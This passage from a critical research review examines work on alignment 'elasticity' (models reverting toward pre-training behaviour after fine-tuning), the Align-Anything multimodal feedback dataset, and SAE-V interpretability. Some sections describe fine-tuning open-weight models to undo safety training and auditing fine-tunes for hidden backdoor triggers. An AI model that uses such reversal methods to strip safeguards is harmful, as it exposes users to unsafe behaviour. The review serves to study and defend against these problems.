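So $L_2' = -kL_1'$. The factor of $k$ is correct, but one fit must improve while the other gets worse. This is because the model is already the best possible code for $\mathcal{D}_1$ and $\mathcal{D}_2$ together before $\mathcal{D}_3$ is added, so a slight change in any direction leaves their combined code length unchanged. Any gain for one dataset is therefore a loss for the other, and the change per item is larger for the smaller dataset. This would be true of any two datasets and almost any slight change to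 the model, so it isn't specific to pre-training.

The July 2025 text has the minus sign. It also switches to code length minus $\log M$, so that smaller really is better, and states that the fit to the large dataset improves while the fit to the small one gets worse. A numerical example gives the reverse. Suppose each mass is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and $k = 100$. Over the four combinations of $X_1$ and $X_2$, the fraction $X_2/(100X_1 + X_2)$ averages about 0.01306, and $1/(k+1)$ is about 0.00990. The code-length slopes, in natural-log units, are therefore

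$$L_2' \approx -0.00316, \qquad L_1' \approx +0.0000316$$

(Both signs flip under the earlier definition, $\log M$ minus the code length.) The code for the alignment data gets shorter because adding a little unrelated data improves the model's fit to the alignment data. Pre-training shaped the mixture almost entirely, so the mixture gave too little probability to responses that were rare in pre-training, and the unrelated data spreads the probability out.

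The error comes from a step where the proof approximates $kX_1 + X_2$ as $kX_1$ but keeps the 1 in $k + 1$. The small terms $X_2$ and 1 matter equally, and the sign of the answer depends on the difference between them. When both are kept, the alignment data gains whenever $k$ is large and the masses vary at all, including under the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution that Ji and colleagues assume. The ACL Anthology lists a second version of the published paper, so the statement may have changed again.

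Even with the signs corrected in the paper's favour, the theorem would still explain the experiments poorly. The proof's formula gives the alignment data a slope of about $1/(k+1)$, which shrinks as pre-training data grows. Only the ratio between the two slopes increases. The theorem would therefore imply that more pre-training makes alignment less sensitive to new data in absolute terms, while the experiments found the opposite.

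### Is going back easier than going forward?

The experiments don't depend on the proof. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model and saved three copies along the way. Each copy answered a set of held-out questions. The team then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones (forward alignment) and later copies on the answers of earlier ones (inverse alignment), and compared the training losses.

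They did this with Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets: Alpaca for general instructions, TruthfulQA for truthfulness and BeaverTails for safety. With three pairs of copies each time, that makes 27 comparisons. Going back gave the lower loss in all 27, but the gap varied from substantial to almost nothing:

| Model and dataset | Copies | Loss going back | Loss going forward |
|---|---|---|---|
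| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Llama2-7B, Alpaca | 1 and 2 | 0.1589 | 0.2018 |
| Llama2-13B, BeaverTails | 2 and 3 | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |
| Llama2-7B, TruthfulQA | 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the same result in all 27 comparisons, even though they share copies and so aren't independent. But the loss adds together how far the model is from its target and how unpredictable the target answers are in themselves. If later copies write more varied answers than earlier ones, training toward a later copy will have the higher loss even for a model with no tendency to return.

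A further test on Llama2-7B partly addresses this. It uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that leaves out the target's own unpredictability. Between copies 1 and 2, the figure was 0.28 going back and 0.46 going forward, and between copies 2 and 3 it was 0.28 and 0.38. The team describes the figure as a change in divergence and takes the smaller one to mean the easier direction. This is better evidence than the losses, but it covers only one model, and none of the copies is the pre-trained model. The test shows that a model returns easily to an earlier stage of its fine-tuning, but applying that result to a return to pre-training is an extrapolation.

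One of the paper's reviewers suggested a more ordinary explanation, transfer learning, in which what a model already knows makes related things easier to learn. The team replied that copy 2 has learned more of the fine-tuning data than copy 1, so by that account it should find copy 3 easier to imitate, and that the Alpaca results contradict this. They do for two of the three models, but the results fit transfer learning in the other seven of the nine model-and-dataset pairs. These are Llama2-7B on Alpaca, where the loss was 0.2143 starting from copy 2 and 0.2346 starting from copy 1, and all six pairs outside Alpaca.

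### Does more alignment mean a faster fall?

In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. One task used favourable and unfavourable film reviews from the IMDb dataset, and a classifier measured the share of the model's continuations that were favourable. The other used safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails, and a separate safety model scored the trained model's responses.

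Models with more positive training began with better scores, fell faster once the negative training started, and finished lower than models with less positive training. The lower finish shows that negative training did not simply pull every model down to the same floor, which would have made the highest-scoring models fall furthest but not end up below the others. On the film reviews, Llama2-7B showed the same pattern when the negative stage used RLHF, DPO, or the related methods KTO and SimPO instead of SFT.

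The scores dropped steeply, then levelled off. The team attributes the drop to rebound and the levelling off to resistance, on the grounds that by then the model is near its pre-training distribution and tends to stay there. But the scores alone can't establish where the model is, because they would also level off if it had fully learned to write unfavourable reviews, and it could then be far from its pre-training distribution.

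The team therefore measured the KL divergence from the pre-trained model directly and counted the unsafe examples needed to bring it below 0.01. Llama2-7B needed 961 unsafe examples after training on 1,000 safe ones but only 729 after training on 10,000, although the extra safety training had moved it further from the pre-trained model (a divergence of 0.27 instead of 0.21). For Gemma-2B, the count fell from 923 to 598.

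This is the paper's best evidence for rebound. Models aligned on more examples needed fewer examples to return to their earlier behavior. The result also meets the formal definition of elasticity at the upper end, where the return took about 7% as much data as the alignment, but barely at the lower end, where 961 examples undid 1,000. The cause is still unclear, because a model that has seen 10,000 question-and-answer pairs has also had more practice with that format and could learn different answers in it more quickly. Training one group of models on neutral answers in the same format would help separate the two explanations.

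When the team reversed the order on the film reviews, training on negative reviews first and positive ones second, the models rebounded in the other direction. Models with more negative training started worse and ended better. So the effect isn't specific to safety, and the title "Language Models Resist Alignment" is slightly misleading, because by the same test models also resist being made worse.

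### Model size and pre-training data

Larger models rebounded more. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger the model, the faster its scores fell at first and the more slowly they fell later. The trend also appeared with DPO and in the reversed experiment. Ji and colleagues take this to mean that elasticity grows with scale. A simpler explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, whatever it teaches. The ratio in the theorem does not include model size, so it doesn't support either explanation over the other.

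To test the effect of the amount of pre-training data, the team used TinyLlama, a small open model with published checkpoints, or copies saved at different points in pre-training. Rebound grew stronger from 0.5 trillion to 3 trillion tokens (word fragments). At 0.1 trillion, it was almost absent, and negative training barely changed how favourable the model's output was. The team suggests there is a threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 trillion tokens, but says it lacked the checkpoints to locate it.

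Data volume does not easily explain that threshold. Even at 1,000 tokens each, 10,000 alignment examples would total 10 million tokens, and 0.1 trillion is ten thousand times as many. If the imbalance caused the effect, the effect should already be large at that point. It seems more likely that the earliest checkpoint was too weak to learn much from a few thousand examples of any kind.

### Open weights, cleaner data and later work

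In discussing policy, Ji and colleagues call the release of model weights a double-edged sword, since outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model but can also fine-tune it for harmful ends. They worry that better techniques for inverse alignment would let people return even a carefully audited model to its unaligned state at very little cost. They want alignment methods that survive fine-tuning. A separate corrector such as Aligner would not help here, because anyone running an open model can leave the corrector out.

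This concern is reasonable, but the earlier finding that fine-tuning removes safety training is enough to support it, whether or not models are elastic. Elasticity matters more for the choice of remedy. If a model does return to its pre-training behaviour, cleaning the pre-training data should limit the harm, because there would be less bad behaviour to return to. The team accepts that data cleaning works but describes it as neither very cost-effective nor very feasible, and gives no figures.

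The paper suggests keeping the amounts of data for different alignment goals as similar as possible, and using the theorem to calculate how much data each new goal needs. It also notes that real datasets overlap in ways the theorem doesn't account for. Because of the error in the signs, the theorem is not yet reliable enough for that calculation. Balancing the amounts of data may still be sensible, but that would need a separate test.

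Two papers from 2026 build on the idea. One, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describes fine-tuning as a contest between a driving force from the current training data and a rebound force inside the model. Its experiments train base models first on an alignment dataset, then on reversed or unrelated data, then on the original alignment data again, to see how the earlier exposure affects relearning. Training in stages is closer to what developers do than training on a single mixture of data. The paper also examines how the narrowness of the training data affects the strength of the rebound, which gives researchers a variable to test besides the amount of data.

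*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses elasticity as its theoretical basis and extends it from whole datasets to single training examples. It repeats the explanation that pre-trained models resist alignment because of the imbalance in data volume. That explanation is the least well-supported part of the original work, and a method for selecting examples would be better supported if it relied on the measured rebound instead.

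## Align-Anything and SAE-V: training and interpreting multimodal models, 2024 onward

Aligner, Stream Aligner and the elasticity experiments all dealt with text-only models. Multimodal models also handle data such as images or sound, and people find their answers harder to judge. For example, a generated video may match the request and look good but show objects moving in impossible ways. In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected preference data for text, images, audio and video, and trained models on written criticism as well as on choices between answers. Lou is third of the paper's 19 authors and one of five "core authors", but the paper does not describe their individual contributions.

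### From written criticism to preference data

The dataset covers eight tasks, including answering questions about an image and making a video from a text description. Ji and colleagues took prompts from 24 existing datasets and collected answers from 27 models. Human annotators and AI models then scored each answer from 0 to 3 on several criteria. Some criteria, such as following the prompt, apply to every task, while others, such as natural motion in video, apply to only one medium. Each answer also has a written critique and suggestions for improving it.

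The paper gives the size of the dataset, align-anything-200k, as 200,000 items. *SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on interpretability, cites the same work but gives 400,000. The original figure is safer for the dataset as published in 2024. The larger number may include later additions or count both answers in each pair, but *SAE-V* doesn't explain it.

Annotators often disagree when they simply compare answers on multimodal tasks, and the critiques address this weakness. Ten annotators compared 100 pairs of answers for each task. They agreed 73.2% of the time on text alone, but only 58.7% to 63.2% on the seven tasks with other media, where random choices would give about 50%. With written feedback, agreement on those seven tasks rose to 64.3% to 70.5%. Some of that rise may be due to suggestion, since a shared critique can sway annotators toward the same verdict even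 if the critique is wrong.

The team's training method, learning from language feedback, has two steps. The first uses supervised fine-tuning to train a feedback model, which learns to write the critique $c$ that an annotator would give to answer $y$ on prompt $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\varphi = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\varphi(c \mid x, y)\right]$$

In the second step, the model to be improved answers a prompt, the feedback model criticises the answer and suggests changes, and the first model uses the suggestions to write a new answer. The old and new answers become a preference pair for DPO or RLHF, with the new one preferred. Aligner's corrections can be used in the same way, but here the model rewrites its own answer.

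The revised answer isn't always better. On held-out prompts, AI judges preferred it in 56.9% to 67.2% of cases, depending on the task. If the training pairs are similar, a third or more of them may mark the worse answer as better, or mark a difference where there is none. The choice of feedback model also matters. When the original model criticised itself, judges preferred its revisions only 33.4% to 47.5% of the time.

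### Gains from language feedback

Ji and colleagues compared their method with ordinary DPO and RLHF on the same number of preference pairs. These are five of the nine combinations of model and test:

| Model and test | Before | DPO | DPO + language feedback | RLHF | RLHF + language feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-Bench (images) | 90.03 | 88.20 | 97.36 | 92.67 | 98.76 |
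| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-Bench (images) | 90.46 | 98.36 | 100.33 | 95.63 | 100.59 |
| Chameleon-7B, InterleavedBench (text and images) | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, Video-ChatGPT | 3.01 | 3.03 | 3.29 | 3.02 | 3.05 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, AIR-Bench (sound) | 6.61 | 6.64 | 6.71 | 6.49 | 6.63 |

(LLaVA-Bench scores are relative to a reference model's answers, so they can exceed 100.)

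Language feedback did better in all 18 comparisons, nine with DPO and nine with RLHF. That consistency is more informative than the paper's headline figure, an average improvement 5.83 times that of ordinary RLHF. Such a ratio can be very large when ordinary training gains little, and it is meaningless when ordinary training lowers the score. On Video-ChatGPT, which has a five-point scale, DPO gained 0.02 points without language feedback and 0.28 with it, a ratio of 14. On LLaVA-Bench, the 13B LLaVA model gained 7.90 points without it and 9.87 with it, a ratio of 1.25.

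It is less clear that the written criticism caused the gains. Most of the ordinary preference pairs came from a mixture of models, while the new pairs contained the trained model's own answers, which may be better training material regardless of the feedback. The task with prompts that call for both text and images partly controls for this, because Chameleon-7B wrote all the dataset's answers to those prompts and is also the model that the team trained. On that task, language feedback still turned a loss of 0.28 under RLHF into a gain of 0.15.

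Ji and colleagues also report that a feedback model trained on a quarter as many items still beat DPO on ordinary preferences. They conclude that a few critiques are more useful than many comparisons. But writing a critique takes longer than making a choice, so the number of items is a poor measure of the effort involved.

No open model at the time could read and produce all four kinds of data, so the team trained separate models for separate tasks. The team also designed a test suite, eval-anything, for the more general models it expected to follow. One half of the suite has 164 questions that require text, sound and pictures together. In one example, a model must identify from the picture that a person is frightened and from the sound that a barking dog is the cause. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process all three, scored highest, with 6.11 out of 10.

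The other half tests whether a model chooses the media that people want and whether its outputs fit together. The tested models called separate programs to make images and sound, so their image scores were nearly identical (9.30 to 9.70) and are a weak measure of the models themselves. The judge that scored how well outputs fit together agreed with people only 66.4% of the time. The published results cover existing models, so they don't test language feedback.

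According to the project's code page, PKU-Alignment's *Align Anything* (2024), the training code became the homework platform for a Peking University course on language models in April 2025 and also supports training models that control robots.

### Sparse autoencoders and Lou's MATS project

Better training data can improve a multimodal model without anyone knowing what changed inside it. Lou's interpretability work uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for such changes. As a model processes each token (a word fragment or a piece of an image), every layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The usual argument for SAEs is that a single entry may mix several concepts, so researchers need another way to separate them.

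An SAE has an encoder, which turns the hidden state $h$ into a strength $z_k$ for each of many features, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions $f_k$ to rebuild the hidden state:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_k z_k f_k$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The first term, the reconstruction loss, penalises lost information. The second penalises heavy use of features, with its weight set by $\lambda$. Suppose $h = (3, 4)$ and the SAE has three features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. It could use the first two at strengths 3 and 4, or only the third at strength 5. Both rebuild $h$ exactly, but the penalties are $7\lambda$ and $5\lambda$, so training favours the single feature. Ideally, such a feature corresponds to something a person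 can name. The lay summary of *SAE-V* gives "Doberman dogs" and "symmetry" as examples.

Lou first worked on this in 2024 in the MATS programme, where he studied how fine-tuning a text model shifts its features. The result appeared on LessWrong as *automating llm auditing with developmental interpretability*. The post addresses the problem that people can fine-tune powerful models to add harmful behaviour or a hidden trigger for it, while auditors lack the resources to examine every modified model closely.

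The method lists the strongest SAE features for each token before and after fine-tuning and measures how much the two lists overlap, both on text related to the fine-tuning task and on general instructions. For example, if eight of the ten strongest features stay the same on general text but only six do on medical text, the model has probably learned something about medicine. In tests on three models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the overlap was lower on the task's own text for every task, and the post reports a difference of more than 15%.

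The post says this "proved" that features related to the fine-tuning target change more than others. That claim is too strong for three small models, and the post acknowledges that its tests are incomplete and the mechanism is unexplained. The comparison also requires text related to the new behaviour, which an auditor would struggle to choose without knowing the hidden trigger.

Later work supports the basic observation. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that hidden states remain very similar after supervised fine-tuning, while the SAE features computed from them diverge significantly. SAEs may be detecting changes that a simple comparison of hidden states misses, or they may be exaggerating small ones. Exaggeration is a particular risk for a ranked list, where a slight change can push a feature out of the top ten. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*,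 Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also fine-tuned the SAE's dictionary of features, so that it could change with the model.

### How SAE-V scores training examples

Lou and Changye Li are joint first authors of *SAE-V*, which appeared at ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference. SAE-V is an ordinary SAE in structure, but the team trained it on the hidden states of multimodal models as they read web pages with text and images. Its main practical use is to choose training data. Lou and colleagues reasoned that an example is more useful if it activates features that connect its text with its image. Their filter works in three steps:

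1. Run a sample of 1,000 examples through the model and record which tokens activate each feature above a set threshold.
2. For each feature, take the five text tokens and five image tokens that activate it most. Pair them by rank and average the similarity of their hidden states.
3. Score every example in the full dataset by adding up the weights of the features it activates.

With $t_i$ and $v_i$ for the hidden states of the text and image tokens, the weight of feature $k$ is

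$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{t_i \cdot v_i}{\lVert t_i \rVert\,\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An example whose active features have weights of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 1.3.

But an example with six active features that each weigh only 0.3 scores 1.8 and ranks higher. The sum therefore favours examples that activate many features, such as those with long texts or crowded pictures. Two simpler filters that don't use the similarity weights help check how much this matters. One counts active features, and the other, the co-occurrence filter, counts only features that both a text token and an image token activate.

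### Reconstruction and the image test

Lou and colleagues first checked whether SAE-V represents multimodal models better than an SAE trained on text alone. Its reconstruction loss was 38.3% of the text-only version's on multimodal models and 50.6% on text models. On Chameleon-7B and the related Anole-7B, the text-only SAE did worse than replacing the hidden state with zeros. The average number of active features also varied greatly:

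| Model | Text-only SAE | SAE-V |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.5 | 192.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 |

The text-only SAE clearly failed on Chameleon, where it used nearly a fifth of its 131,072 features at once. The comparison on LLaVA-NeXT is less clear because SAE-V used twice as many features as the text-only SAE. An SAE with more active features can usually reconstruct a hidden state more accurately, so some of SAE-V's advantage may come from being less sparse.

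In *Are SAE features from the Base Model still meaningful to LLaVA?*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues reported better results for text-trained SAEs. In an image-classification task, features from the base text model performed nearly as well as LLaVA's image encoder. The two results are compatible, because telling objects apart requires much less information than reconstructing the whole hidden state. The architectures also differ, since LLaVA converts images into a form that an existing language model can process, whereas Chameleon was trained on text and image tokens together.

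A second test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Lou and colleagues removed patches of each image according to the patches' SAE-V scores and had the model classify the rest. With half the patches left, accuracy was close to its level on the full image. With a quarter left, it was still near 70% for three of the four scoring methods, and all four clearly beat random removal. In a photograph of a dog, almost all the remaining patches were on the dog.

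So SAE-V's features respond to the informative parts of an image. But counting active features was among the three best methods, so the test provides little evidence for the similarity weights in particular.

### The filtering runs

For the main experiment, Lou and colleagues took 40,000 image questions from Align-Anything, filtered them to various sizes, trained models on the remainder with DPO and scored them on LLaVA-Bench. They repeated the experiment with Chameleon and with RLAIF-V, another preference dataset. The last column gives the full-data score that each reported percentage implies:

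| Model and data | Filter | Data kept | Score | Reported share of full-data score | Implied full-data score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Align-Anything | Co-occurrence | 50% | 108.17 | 115% | 94.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, Align-Anything | Similarity | 20% | 104.20 | 108% | 96.5 |
| Chameleon-7B, Align-Anything | Similarity | 70% | 52.13 | 120% | 43.4 |
| Chameleon-7B, RLAIF-V | Similarity | 10% | 54.23 | 125% | 43.4 |

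The first two rows use the same model and data, so their full-data scores should match, but they differ by more than rounding can explain. The two results are 115% and about 111% if 94.1 is correct, or about 112% and 108% if 96.5 is correct. The implied scores in the last two rows match even though the datasets differ. That may be a coincidence, or the team may have used one baseline for both. Filtered data still did better, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

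*SAE-V* claims "more than 110% performance with less than 50% data" in its abstract. By the reported percentages, the RLAIF-V result meets that description, but neither LLaVA result does, because one used exactly half the data and the other reached only 108%. The best LLaVA score came from the co-occurrence filter, which ignores the similarity weights. The similarity filter was more consistent and beat random selection at every data size on LLaVA-NeXT, which is better evidence for it than any single high score.

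Each headline figure is the highest score from several filtered runs, and picking the highest tends to favor lucky runs. The problem is worse on LLaVA-Bench because the version the Align-Anything team used has only 90 questions about 30 images.

Lou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.84 between a trained model's average similarity score and its benchmark result, so a straight line would account for about 70% of the variation in benchmark results. This doesn't show that raising the similarity score would improve a model, because the models differ in how much data they trained on and how the team selected it, and either could affect both numbers.

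IFD, a rival filter designed for text data, reached a slightly higher peak than SAE-V. Lou and colleagues prefer SAE-V because IFD needs an extra trained model, and they describe their filter as needing none. But SAE-V is itself an extra network that took 30,000 training steps on eight high-end processors. Its real advantage is that developers can train it once for a model and then use it on many datasets.

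All the filtering runs used models with seven billion parameters and a single image-understanding benchmark. "Alignment" in the paper's title means only training on preference data. The experiments don't test whether models trained on the filtered data are safer or more honest. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why the filter works.

### Later multimodal SAEs and the question of usefulness

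*Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) credits Lou's work as the first to extend SAE-based data selection to multimodal data. An earlier method for text chose a subset whose examples together activated as many features as possible. SAE-V scores each example separately, so it could keep many near-duplicates. *Mind the Tail* (2026) also selects images by their SAE features, but it measures value logarithmically, so additional images with the same features add less and less.

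Research since 2025 has also raised doubts about SAE-V's central assumption, that one feature can represent the same concept in text and images. According to *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026), ordinary SAEs trained on models that match images with captions tend to learn features that each represent only text or only images. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) studies a possible reason, that a concept may have different directions in text and images. An SAE could then split "dog" into a text feature and an image feature. Neither would activate strongly on both text and image tokens, so SAE-V's filter would miss the connection. Nobody has shown how often this happens in the models Lou and colleagues used.

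Newer designs try to connect text and image features. *VL-SAE* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) maps text and images to a single set of concepts. *SAVERA* (2026) uses a shared encoder with separate decoders, so one feature can have a different direction in each medium.

Researchers still dispute whether SAEs are useful enough to justify training them. Lou and colleagues noted that there were few ways to evaluate SAEs beyond reconstruction loss, and they offered data filtering as another. It is a reasonable practical test, but it doesn't show that the features are meaningful to people, because the filter uses only the similarity of the tokens that activate a feature, not the feature's meaning. It would also help to know whether the same similarity measure works on the raw hidden states without an SAE, but *SAE-V* doesn't include that comparison.

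According to *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), SAEs are also a practical way to examine a model's internals, with uses that range from probing what the model knows to tracing behaviour relevant to safety.

Changing a feature and watching the output is a more direct test of what the feature means. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked a LLaVA-NeXT model for a story about Alice and Bob based on an image. The story began in a cozy living room. When they raised the activation of a feature that responded to canoes and kayaks, the model wrote a story in which Alice and Bob went paddling instead.
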